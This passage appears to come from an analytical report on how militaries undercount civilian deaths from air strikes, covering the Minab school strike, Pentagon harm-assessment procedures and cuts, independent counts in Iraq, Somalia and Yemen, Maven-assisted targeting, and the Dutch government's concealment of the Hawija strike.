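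Withholding the causes is a clearer case of concealment. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what service members had told investigators, even though it could have helped other commanders avoid mistakes while strikes on Iran continued. Congress did not have access to the findings either. American responsibility had been widely reported since March, so the secrecy now mainly hides who ignored the warnings and who approved the target.

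### The check most likely to have saved the school

Acting on the warnings about old data would most plausibly have stopped the strike. The changes to the building were visible from above, so this required only existing technology, an analyst with a current image, and a commander willing to wait for the answer. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database might also have worked, but somebody would still have had to read the analyst's note and correct the entry. The final approver was less able to catch the error, because by then the file described a lawful target.

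A second look might not have caught the error, since earlier reviewers had left the label unchanged. The analyst would have had to check what the building was now used for, as well as whether it was still there. Comparing the label with a public map could have helped, and some targeting experts want software to do this automatically and send any mismatch to a person.

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More warnings will help only if commanders cannot dismiss them as easily as they did in February. For example, the software could withhold a target's coordinates until a named analyst signs and dates a fresh check.

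## How many wrongful deaths do official reviews miss?

A UN mission, satellite analysts and Pentagon insiders helped explain the Minab school strike. Most strikes get far less attention. If anyone checks them for civilian deaths, it is usually the force that carried them out. The few researchers who have tested those reviews on the ground have found many deaths that the reviews missed.

Official and independent counts both include civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged acceptable, so neither is a count of moral errors. But a force can't ask whether a death was wrongful if it doesn't know that it killed someone.

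### How an assessment works

Under the US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a command should start an assessment whenever it gets information that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians. The information can come from the unit's own damage report, or from relatives, journalists, aid groups or social media. A destroyed house or clinic doesn't automatically lead to an assessment, because each regional commander decides which kinds of property damage to assess.

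The process has four steps:

1. Intake. A civilian harm assessment cell, a team that serves the commander, collects the date, time and place of the incident and any sign that a US operation caused the harm. If something is missing, the staff should try to get it from whoever made the report.
2. Initial review. Staff search the command's records for an operation that fits. If they find none, they may recommend dropping the case.
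3. Assessment. Reviewers who took no part in the strike weigh whatever evidence is reasonably available from inside and outside the government.
4. Decision. The commander, or someone the commander appoints, approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation.

The test is whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The American-led coalition against Islamic State called claims that passed this test "credible". Under the 2023 rules, a claim passes if there is reason to believe it and no stronger reason to doubt it. Reviewers don't need video, so a convincing witness could be enough. A claim that fails may still be true but badly documented.

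The initial review depends on a complete log of strikes, so many true claims could fail if strikes are missing from it. An Air Force captain who assessed claims against the coalition said it had "100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed". In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal report that they sent the coalition the coordinates of every site they visited in Iraq and found that the captain's statement was not always true.

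Even a complete log helps only if staff search a wide enough area and period. Suppose a villager reports a strike near a village "after evening prayers", and the log records one 3 kilometres away and two hours later. Staff who search within 2 kilometres and one hour will find nothing and may close a genuine case. The rules call for "appropriately sized" search windows but don't specify a size.

Reviewers must be independent of the strike, but the regional commander who approves their finding is accountable for the operation and so has a stake in the decision. New evidence can reopen a case if someone submits it.

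### What a camera in the air cannot show

Video from a drone or jet shows roofs, yards and streets. If a family is already indoors when the aircraft arrives and nobody comes out, the crew can watch the house for forty minutes without seeing a civilian. An infrared camera doesn't help much, because it can't see through a roof. After the strike the bodies lie under rubble, and the aircraft may leave before neighbours start digging.

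A reviewer who later replays the video sees what the crew saw. The file then has two entries of "No civilians observed", and the second looks like independent confirmation even though it comes from the same camera.

Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, compared first damage reports with later inquiries on the ground. In a sample of air strikes that the inquiries confirmed had killed or injured civilians, the first reports from the air had missed the casualties about nine times out of ten.

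This finding shows that a damage report mentioning no civilians is very weak evidence that none died. The nine-in-ten figure doesn't apply to all damage reports, because Lewis started from cases with confirmed casualties. The sample also leaves out strikes that nobody investigated on the ground.

### The 2022 reform and the cuts

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, a reform plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions that it meant to finish by the end of September 2025. The plan provided for assessment cells, teams to brief commanders on civilian life in an area, and "red teams" to challenge mistaken target identifications. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to support the commands with analysis and training. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts, according to CIVIC (2024), an organisation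 that works to protect civilians in war.

The plan was behind schedule before any cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the committee in charge did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and that many parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. Still, by February 2025, seven objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete.

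That month the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed drastic cuts. Hegseth had not announced a decision on their proposals by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline.

One of the losses was a shared database of civilian harm reports, which the Army had expected to start using in October 2025 but stopped funding. The database would have made patterns easier to notice, such as one unit repeatedly rejecting claims from the same district. In May 2026, on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the US commander running the war in Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that staff could have used the database to corroborate them.

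In early 2025, Hegseth asked the regional and other top commanders to choose among three options for cutting the civilian-protection programme. Nine chose the smallest cut, which would have removed 65% of the staff, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen.

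US Central Command had 16 people on this work and said it needed at least nine. ProPublica's sources say it had one when the Iran war began. A Central Command spokesman denied this to the Associated Press, in *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, but gave no other number. Wes Bryant, who used to run harm assessments at the Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there had known the no-strike list was out of date and that work on updating it stopped after the cuts.

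Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could help nine people get through more reports, but it can't interview survivors whom nobody has contacted.

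The Army's leadership called the programme redundant, and Hegseth thought it got in the way of "maximum lethality". But Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The commanders are more persuasive because they run the operations that the programme supposedly hindered, and they had little to gain by contradicting Hegseth.

In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed bringing the programme back with 70 full-time staff. ProPublica reported in August that this partial revival might happen soon. Meanwhile, outsiders have less information to check. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and harm assessments in 2025, and it has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

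### Checking official counts at the strike sites

Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). To calculate a rate, which notorious cases alone could not give them, they examined 103 air strikes in a sample area, whether or not anyone had complained. They interviewed witnesses and asked the coalition about each location, partly to exclude bombs dropped by the Iraqi air force.

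One in five of those strikes had killed a civilian. The coalition's figure was 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). The surveyed rate was 31 times the official one.

Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes this as deaths being up to 31 times higher than acknowledged, which isn't quite right. The figure compares shares of strikes, and the number of deaths could differ by a larger or smaller factor.

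With 103 strikes, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true rate in an area like this could be as low as 12%, which is still 19 times the official figure. The sample came from one part of Iraq, and strikes on isolated desert positions probably killed civilians less often, so it would be a mistake to multiply one in five by 14,000 and conclude that 2,800 strikes were deadly.

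One of the bombed houses in Mosul belonged to Basim Razzo. In September 2015, the coalition mistook it for an Islamic State headquarters and killed four members of his family there. Officials eventually admitted the mistake.

Khan then obtained 5,400 pages of the military's own records, including about 1,300 assessments, through a lawsuit by lawyers at RCFP, a press-freedom organisation. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), The New York Times analysed the assessments together, which military officials admitted they had never done. Its reporters also visited more than 100 casualty sites. They sampled both claims the military had accepted and claims it had dismissed, and in Afghanistan they added cases missing from the files.

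At the time, the military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times found hundreds of deaths missing from that count, and many claims that reviewers had dismissed after hardly looking at them. Because most of this work began with claims, it tests how well the military reviewed them, but it can't show what share of all strikes killed civilians. The 2017 survey could show that share for its sample area.

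The gap was even wider in Somalia. In 2019 Africa Command said that 110 air strikes had killed 800 "terrorists" and no civilians. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) that this was "just not plausible". Africa Command later admitted two civilian deaths in more than a decade, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139. Some of that gap may come from how the military classified the dead. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting standards made the military more likely to count dead civilians as combatants.

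For years Britain's Ministry of Defence acknowledged one civilian death in the war on Islamic State, from a drone strike in Syria in March 2018. According to figures it released in 2019, the RAF killed about 4,000 fighters in Iraq and Syria. A ratio of 4,000 fighters to one civilian, in a war fought partly over crowded cities, suggests that the ministry was failing to find civilian deaths. However, British crews may have been more careful than their allies, and nobody has done a survey like Khan and Gopal's for British strikes alone. A report by the Ceasefire Centre concluded that Britain does not investigate civilian harm consistently, according to Airwars (2025).

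The American figures for Yemen in 2025 come much closer to the independent ones. The Pentagon accepted that it had killed 153 civilians in three incidents during a seven-week campaign of more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthis. Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 deaths, according to Responsible Statecraft. The official count covers about two-thirds of the deaths Airwars recorded but only a tenth of the incidents.

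Nearly all of the officially counted deaths occurred in two incidents, which killed 80 people at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Such disasters leave many witnesses and are hard to overlook. If Airwars is right, the other 71 or so deaths occurred in 27 smaller incidents that killed two or three people each.

Independent figures can also be too low. Airwars first counted three or four civilian deaths from a strike on a house in Sanaa, and the Pentagon later accepted five. The Pentagon's total may rise, because it still had 15 Yemen cases under assessment. It can take years to acknowledge a death, and the same annual report included one in Somalia from 2018. The report left out people killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, as CBS News explained in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

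### What carries over to automated targeting

These studies measured how well military organisations notice whom they have killed. They did not test software, so the one-in-five rate from Iraq can't be used to estimate how often an automated system would go wrong. Such a system might do better or worse than the people who chose those targets.

Official reviews have the same blind spots whether a person or a program chose the target. In both cases, a roof hides a family from the camera, and the same assessment cells review the strike afterwards.

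Missed deaths could also spoil the software's training. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes that the software proposed, 100 of them wrongly kill civilians, and reviewers catch only 10 of those. Engineers who retrain the software on the force's records would teach it that the other 90 wrongful strikes were correct.

One advantage for investigators is that software mistakes tend to repeat, because every copy of the same version reacts to the same pattern in the same way. If an inquiry found that a program had mistaken a water tank for a rocket launcher, staff could search for every other strike where that version had flagged something similar, provided they knew which strikes used the software.

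The US military apparently doesn't always know how many wrongful deaths official reviews miss. An American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024, on a night when US forces hit more than 85 targets. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's image recognition had helped find the targets. The military later acknowledged that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

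A spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the records can't show whether anyone used AI, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that no one did.

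Harm assessments would not have filled the gap. Airwars has read hundreds of them and found that they cover whether civilians were harmed, but not the technology used to choose the target. A reviewer could therefore confirm every death that Maven contributed to without learning that Maven was involved.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths?

The missing records also limit Shabibi's comparison of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there and the two years after. In this comparison, the best-known attempt to measure the software's effect, both strikes and civilian deaths rose sharply.

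Every strike in the later period counts as "after Maven", whether or not anyone used Maven for it. Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes involved AI that finding enough cases for firm conclusions is "nigh impossible".

The share of strikes that harmed civilians is more informative than the totals. According to Bot Mutiny, that share rose from roughly one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to more than one in five (31 or a few more of 153). With so few strikes, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk per strike had not changed.

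Even if the increase is real, Maven is only one possible cause. The Trump administration reportedly loosened the strike rules in March 2017. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. Local reporters may also have become better at recording strikes, which would raise the count even if the actual number of deaths stayed the same.

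From March to December 2017, the looser rules applied but Maven had not arrived. A researcher could separate some of these causes by comparing strikes from those nine months with strikes from 2018. If the share that harmed civilians had already jumped by the summer of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. There would be few strikes to compare, and the other changes would still complicate the result. The Pentagon could run a much better test by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules.

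Maven's early performance gives some reason for suspicion. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%. But those figures are not specific to Somalia, and developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from that country.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. As Shabibi says, the Somali figures don't support this claim, but they also don't show that Maven made things worse for civilians.

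The 2019 strike on Barakat's vehicle at Barisha, Syria, is better evidence of what the software can contribute to a single attack. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away, so the strike would probably not have happened without Maven's detection.

That is a causal link, which the totals from Somalia can't establish. It doesn't settle whether the strike was wrongful, because the military rejected Barakat's account. Maven's role in the strike became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, so for almost seven years no outsider could have included Barisha in a study of AI and civilian harm.

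### Estimating the cases on nobody's list

Comparing an official list with an independent one reveals deaths that officials missed. Some deaths are on neither list, and statisticians can estimate their number from how much the two lists overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

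Suppose officials have recorded 40 wrongful strikes, outside investigators have recorded 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The outsiders found 20 of the 40 official cases, or half. If they also found half of all the cases there are, their 100 must be half of the total, which is therefore 200. In general:

total ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 100 / 20 = 200

Here n1 is the number of official cases, n2 the number of outside cases, and m the number on both lists. The two lists together contain 40 + 100 − 20 = 120 different strikes, so about 80 of the estimated 200 are on neither. Because only 20 strikes are on both lists, the estimate is uncertain, and even if chance were the only source of error, the true total could be anywhere from about 150 to 250.

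The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a strike more or less likely to be on the other. In practice the lists are often linked. The table shows how this affects the estimate when the true total is 200 in every row.

| Situation | Official | Outside | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 40 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Outsiders pass many of their cases to officials | 40 | 100 | 32 | 125 |
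| Officials mostly learn of strikes in areas outsiders can't reach | 40 | 100 | 8 | 500 |
| Staff fail to recognise a quarter of the matches | 40 | 100 | 15 | 267 |

Referrals from outsiders inflate the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. In the second row, the two lists together contain 108 different strikes. An analyst would estimate that 17 more were missing from both, but the real number is 92.

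Lists can also overlap too much even when their compilers have no contact, because large incidents are easier to find than small ones. Suppose that 40 of the 200 strikes killed many people and 160 killed one or two. Officials find 30 of the large incidents and 10 of the small ones, while outsiders find 36 large and 64 small. If the lists are otherwise independent, they will share about 27 large incidents and 4 small ones. The formula then gives 40 × 100 / 31, or about 129 strikes, far below the actual 200.

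An analyst can correct this by treating the two sizes separately:

- large incidents: 30 × 36 / 27 = 40
- small incidents: 10 × 64 / 4 = 160

The sum is 200 again. This works only if the analyst knows what makes some incidents easier to find and has enough matches in each group. The small incidents have only four matches, and one more or fewer would change that estimate by dozens. A third list from another source, such as hospital records, would help show whether the first two were linked.

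The Yemen figures show how badly linked lists can mislead. Airwars recorded 30 incidents, and the Pentagon accepted 3, all of which Airwars had referred to the military. If those 3 are among the 30, the formula gives 3 × 30 / 3 = 30, which would mean that Airwars had found every incident in the campaign. But the perfect overlap shows only that officials accepted some of the cases Airwars sent them. Without those referrals, the official list would be empty and the formula could not give an estimate.

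## When are errors hidden rather than missed?

If an official list leaves out a deadly strike, the list alone can't show whether nobody in the force knew about the deaths or somebody knew and kept quiet. To call an error concealed, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. Who in the force knew of the harm or suspected it.
2. When they knew.
3. Whom they had a duty to tell.
4. What they told those people instead.

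Suppose a squadron reports on Monday that it saw no civilians. On Wednesday an analyst notices a body on the video and emails headquarters, and on Friday a spokesperson repeats Monday's report. Monday's report was an honest mistake. If someone at headquarters had read the email and let the spokesperson go ahead, Friday's statement was concealment. If no one had opened the email, the force had failed to pass on what it knew, which is bad but not concealment. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the email and a record of who opened it.

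The duty matters because armed forces don't have to tell everyone everything. An officer who informs a prosecutor but not a newspaper may have done all the rules require. People can also disclose a fact to one body and hide it from another, as happened after a Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015.

### What the planners of the Hawija strike missed

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a group of sheds in Hawija where Islamic State was building car bombs. The sheds held far more explosives than the planners had expected, and the secondary explosion destroyed the surrounding industrial zone and part of the residential district next to it. At least 70 civilians died, according to the government-appointed Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025). PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents* gives a figure of 85 or more. People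 chose and approved the target, pilots flew the aircraft, and nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon was involved.

The planners had estimated that the attack might kill one civilian by day and none by night, so the Dutch moved it from 9 p.m. to midnight. But the standard method for estimating harm did not include secondary explosions, and the nearest residential districts were only 150 to 250 metres away.

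The planners also misjudged the "industrial zone". In Iraq, people live in such areas as well as work in them. Families of shopkeepers and factory workers lived in this one, and people who had fled the fighting elsewhere were sheltering in its warehouses. The Sorgdrager commission concluded that both the Dutch and the American military should have known this. It also thought that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by approving the attack with so little intelligence and homes so close.

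The commission found no sign that anyone involved knew beforehand how much explosive was in the sheds. The error was therefore undetected at the time of the attack, though some of it was avoidable.

### What Dutch officials knew, and what they said

That changed within hours. The table below draws on the 2025 report, the commission's addendum (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026), and a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

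| Date | What officials knew | What they told others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2015 | The Dutch commander in Jordan warns the defence ministry of possible civilian deaths; American photographs show damage to residential districts | The commander's draft after-action report, a form meant for prosecutors, mentions destroyed industrial buildings but no suspected deaths |
| 9–23 June 2015 | The minister is at a briefing on the attack on 9 June; on 15 June the ministry receives an American report calling civilian deaths credible | On 23 June the minister, Jeanine Hennis, writes to parliament that she knows of no civilian deaths from Dutch operations |
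| Early 2016 | The ministry receives a fuller American investigation, which considers civilian deaths likely | The ministry tells prosecutors of the suspicion, about eight months after the attack |
| April 2018 | Prosecutors have finished examining four Dutch attacks | Ministers tell parliament that an attack on a car-bomb factory very probably killed civilians, but give no place or number |
| November 2019 | Journalists have identified the attack as Dutch | The new minister, Ank Bijleveld, confirms this and puts the dead at about 70 |

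Hennis's letter of 23 June meets all four conditions. The ministry had received the American report eight days earlier, and the Dutch constitution requires ministers to give parliament the information it asks for. A week later Hennis went further and told members of parliament that precision weapons let the Netherlands choose its targets very carefully.

The best defence of the letter is that "credible" meant only more likely than not, and that the fuller investigation was still under way. But Hennis could have truthfully written that the ministry was looking into one attack, without revealing where it took place.

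Hennis may have known less than the ministry's staff. At the briefing on 9 June, officials showed a video lasting 2 minutes and 17 seconds, which left out the damage to the residential districts. According to the addendum, an officer in The Hague had helped prepare it for American publicity about a successful attack, and had masked details that would identify the aircraft as Dutch. The Americans dropped the publicity plan on 5 June, when their first findings pointed to civilian deaths. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament from Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, says instead that the Dutch detachment made the video for the coalition's headquarters in Qatar. Whatever its purpose, the video was a poor basis for judging the damage. The commission thought that even these images should have prompted Hennis to inform parliament in confidence.

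Reuters reported the deaths at the time, and the Pentagon said three weeks after the attack that it would formally investigate, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). But the Dutch government kept its responsibility secret for more than four years, so the public did not know whose aircraft had caused the deaths, and survivors did not know which government to ask for an explanation or for money.

In November 2019 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, denied any attempt at a cover-up (DutchNews.nl, *There was no cover up over Iraq casualties, prime minister tells MPs*, 2019). Nobody has proved that several officials agreed on a plan to hide information, but concealment only requires that people who knew, or had strong reason to suspect, kept the information from a parliament that was asking for it.

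### A form that left out suspicions

Whether the Dutch commander concealed anything is harder to say, because official inquiries disagree about the commander's duty.

After each attack, the commander filled in an after-action report, which the public prosecution service used to decide whether to investigate. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Netherlands, prosecutors had trained the commanders before departure and told them to include suspected civilian deaths. The commander in Jordan saw the footage and thought at once that the explosion might have killed civilians, but left this out of the report. The Sorgdrager commission concluded that the commander should have included it.

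A separate inquiry by three outside experts cleared the commander in December 2025. According to Brekelmans's letter, the experts read every form from October 2014 to the end of 2016 and found that commanders had filled them all in the same way, reporting only what they or a coalition partner had observed. Only one of the more than 500 forms mentioned suspected civilian deaths.

The experts took this as evidence that the commander had followed normal practice. That seems a fair judgment of the commander, who had phoned the ministry within hours to say that civilians might be dead and then began gathering information. But the same finding is damning for the system. If each form covered one attack, and Dutch attacks killed civilians at only a tenth of the rate that Khan and Gopal found in their sample area of Iraq, about ten of the 500 attacks would have killed civilians. Pilots can't see inside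 buildings, so a rule of reporting only what they saw would keep most of those deaths from the prosecutors even if nobody lied.

After the commander's phone call, the duty to inform prosecutors fell to the ministry. The addendum says the ministry must tell prosecutors without delay if it learns of possible civilian deaths after the form has been submitted, but here it took eight months. The ministry's legal department told the commission that before June 2020 there was no specific procedure for this, only an assumption that it would happen. An unwritten duty is easy to neglect and hard to enforce. The ministry has since promised prosecutors in writing that it will report suspicions directly.

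### The video that still existed

Early on the morning after the attack, another Dutch F-16 flew over Hawija and filmed the damage in daylight. The commission learned of this recording from documents and interviews and asked for it repeatedly over a year and a half. In November 2022 the ministry answered that the images did not exist. It said that staff had judged them not worth keeping, and that new data had overwritten them the next day.

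This was false. On 24 March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the newspaper de Volkskrant quoted an anonymous senior defence official who did not believe the recording had been destroyed. Three days later the minister phoned Sorgdrager to say it had turned up at the air base in Leeuwarden. It lasts nearly four and a half minutes and shows that the blast had flattened the industrial zone and destroyed part of a neighbouring residential district.

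In April 2025 the Sorgdrager commission said it could not yet tell whether the ministry had misinformed it on purpose. Two inquiries then reached conclusions that are difficult to reconcile:

| | Sorgdrager commission | Brouwer commission |
|---|---|---|
| Was the recording available during the first inquiry? | Yes, and easy to search for since late 2024 | Yes, at two air bases |
| Why did the ministry not hand it over? | It showed a lack of willingness and made no targeted effort | Misunderstandings, staff changes, confused terms and poor organisation |
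| Did it reach The Hague in early June 2015? | At least part of it did | Only a fragment of about seven seconds, most likely, before 8 June |
| Conclusion | Officials and soldiers obstructed the search for the truth | Nothing indicates that anyone withheld it on purpose |

Brekelmans set up a commission under Harm Brouwer to find out what had happened to the recording. The two commissions' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because people can obstruct an inquiry through carelessness. Both commissions agree that the ministry had the recording and said it didn't.

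The disagreement about what reached The Hague is more serious. The deputy chief of defence told the Sorgdrager commission that images from the second flight had arrived there on 4 June 2015, and that they made it clear that civilians must have died. Another officer was almost certain of having seen them there. Years later, both may have been remembering the short fragment or American pictures. Nobody can now check the exact wording of their testimony, because the commission destroyed its interview records four weeks after publishing its report, as its rules required. The recording turned up about a month after that.

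The available evidence doesn't prove that the false statement about the video was deliberate concealment. Hennis's 2015 letter is a much stronger case of concealment, and it doesn't depend on the video. The Brouwer commission pointed out that American drone images were sharper than the F-16's and soon reached the ministry anyway. Those images were enough for the Americans to call civilian deaths credible within days.

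The experts who cleared the commander watched the same recording and saw large-scale damage but no sign of civilian deaths. They noted that normal life had resumed. The Sorgdrager commission thought the Dutch footage made it extremely unlikely that nobody had died. The commission's reading is more convincing, because an observer who sees people walking about the next morning learns very little about who is under the rubble.

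### Milder ways to hide an error

Officials can keep an error out of sight without denying it. The Dutch government used several methods between 2015 and 2020.

An error can stay hidden even after it is disclosed if the disclosure omits the details needed to identify it. The ministers' letter of April 2018 accurately described the attack on the car-bomb factory, saying that secondary explosions had destroyed other buildings and that civilians had very probably died. But it gave no date, place or number of deaths, so readers could not connect it with the widely reported disaster in Hawija. The same letter described an attack on a supposed Islamic State headquarters that turned out to be a house. That description and the date in the chief of defence's notes, September 2015, match the strike on Basim Razzo's home in Mosul, though the passage names neither the family nor the city.

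**Totals without incidents.** The American-led coalition added the 70 deaths in Hawija to its published total in April 2017, but the accompanying list of incidents did not mention Hawija until December 2019. In the meantime, readers of the monthly reports could see the total but could not find the event. The US defense secretary, Mark Esper, blamed the omission on an administrative error.

A government can keep its own count of civilian casualties at zero for a long time by demanding certainty before it counts a death. In December 2019 the Dutch government still maintained that the Hawija deaths were not among the "confirmed" civilian casualties. A US Central Command spokesperson told the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC that the coalition had been counting them for at least a year and a half.

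**Mixing fighters with civilians.** The Dutch minister had also described the 70 dead as Islamic State fighters and civilians, whereas the American figure of 70 covered only civilians. Fighters may well have died in the sheds too, but counting them in the same 70 makes the number of civilians look smaller. Officials need no new evidence to do this, and outsiders can't correct it without a list of names.

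Errors can stay hidden when officials describe checks that did not happen. In May 2020 the minister told parliament that experts had separately assessed the risk of secondary explosions before the attack. The commission found no trace of such an assessment, and the two Dutch officers who thought they might be the "experts" said they had not made one. The minister had also described continuous checks "right into the cockpit", but on this kind of mission the pilots release their bombs at night, from far away and at great height, and can't see enough to reconsider.

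These last claims came after journalists had exposed the attack, which is a reason to keep checking what officials say even after they admit the main fact. The claims also matter for judging limits on targeting, because an MP who believed them would have counted two safeguards that were not in place.

Officials can also stay silent by pointing to a pending inquiry. Ministers told parliament in 2018 that the defence ministry starts an additional investigation at once whenever civilians may have died. But after Hawija, the ministry sent an officer to Qatar for a few days to gather facts and began an internal inquiry only in January 2016. The Sorgdrager commission accused the minister and the ministry's leaders of hiding behind the American investigations. Officials can stay silent even after an inquiry ends if they don't release its report, as with the Pentagon's report on Minab.

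### Do the reasons for secrecy fit the dates?

One of the two main reasons Dutch ministers gave for saying so little was the safety of the pilots and of the Netherlands. This was a serious concern in 2015, because Dutch aircraft were flying over territory held by Islamic State, and a pilot who came down there could have faced revenge for a particular attack. That danger could justify withholding the aircraft's nationality from the public for a time.

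Concern for the pilots' safety could not justify telling parliament that there were no known deaths. Ministers can brief MPs in confidence, as the chief of defence did in June 2017 when he described the investigations then under way. The safety argument also weakened with time. The last Dutch F-16s came home on 31 December 2018, yet Bijleveld was still citing the pilots' safety in October 2019. She added that the coalition's members had agreed to put safety first, but the commission found that there was no such agreement and that each country decided for itself what to publish. Canada had been open about its own attacks, including whether they killed civilians.

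The other reason was that comment might interfere with an investigation. Hennis told parliament in June 2017 that she could not discuss cases that prosecutors were examining. This rule is normal and may explain the silence from 2016 until the prosecutors finished. It can't explain June 2015, when prosecutors had no Hawija investigation because the ministry had not told them of any suspected deaths.

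Armed forces also say, rightly, that first reports are often wrong. The planners had expected no deaths, and on the morning of 3 June nobody in The Hague could have known how many people had died, so a cautious statement that day could have been mistaken and still honest. The Americans had provisionally judged the reports of civilian deaths credible by 5 June, and they made that finding final on 12 June. If the report took a few days to reach The Hague, early confusion was no longer an excuse after about 15 June, a week before Hennis wrote to parliament.

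The US Navy's first statements about the Iran Air case were wrong in several respects, but within the same year the Pentagon published an inquiry that contradicted them. After Hawija, the Dutch parliament did not get a corrected account until November 2019. A government that has made an honest mistake has good reason to correct it once it knows better, so a long delay is evidence that the error was hidden, though it can't show who was responsible for the delay.

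### What happened to those responsible

The main consequences were apologies and new rules. Hennis had resigned in October 2017, but over a mortar accident in Mali. According to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the Sorgdrager report found that Hennis had repeatedly misinformed parliament. The Dutch cabinet apologised for this in March 2025, as Bijleveld had done in 2019. In January 2026 Brekelmans visited Hawija and repeated the cabinet's apology for the strike's effects. The cabinet still considers the attack lawful.

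The Netherlands spent about €4.5 million on rebuilding in Hawija, including shops and the electricity network, but paid nothing to individual survivors. The town's mayor told the Sorgdrager commission that people were angry about this. In June 2026 parliament asked the government to look into limited payments to individuals with well-documented cases. The defence ministry replied that the cabinet had decided against individual payments in 2020 and chosen community projects instead (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026, in *Reactie motie lid Piri (PRO), juni 2026*). During the same debate an MP proposed a vote of no confidence in the defence minister because parliament had been misinformed (Dobbe, 2026, in *Motie van het lid Dobbe*).

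The new rules are more promising. A 2020 agreement requires the ministry to tell parliament within a week if it opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian deaths. Brekelmans says it has already done so for a suspected case in Mosul in 2016. There is also now a public procedure for handling reports of civilian deaths and a contact point for submitting them. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* describes further commitments from March 2025. The one-week rule gives outsiders a deadline they can check, but officials could still avoid it by not opening an investigation.

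### Which channels brought the facts out

No single source exposed the whole story of Hawija, and each depended on something that a government or an armed group could withhold.

| Channel | What it revealed | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters with local sources | Dozens of people had died | Danger to witnesses |
| NOS and NRC | The aircraft were Dutch | Officials who refuse to confirm |
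| American freedom-of-information law | Parts of the American investigations | Redactions and long waits |
| An official speaking anonymously | The ministry's account of the lost video was doubtful | Fear of losing a job |
| Parliament | The ministry's own account of the attack, and then an independent inquiry | Ministers who give wrong answers |
| The Sorgdrager commission | Who had known what, and when | A ministry that controls the archive |
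| A review of all after-action reports | Commanders almost never recorded suspicions | A ministry that doesn't order one |

Journalists and insiders are good at exposing single events, especially large ones. A blast that destroys a district leaves hundreds of witnesses, and an insider can point to one missing recording. But journalists and insiders are unlikely to uncover an attack that killed two people in a farmhouse, and insiders can reveal only what they have seen.

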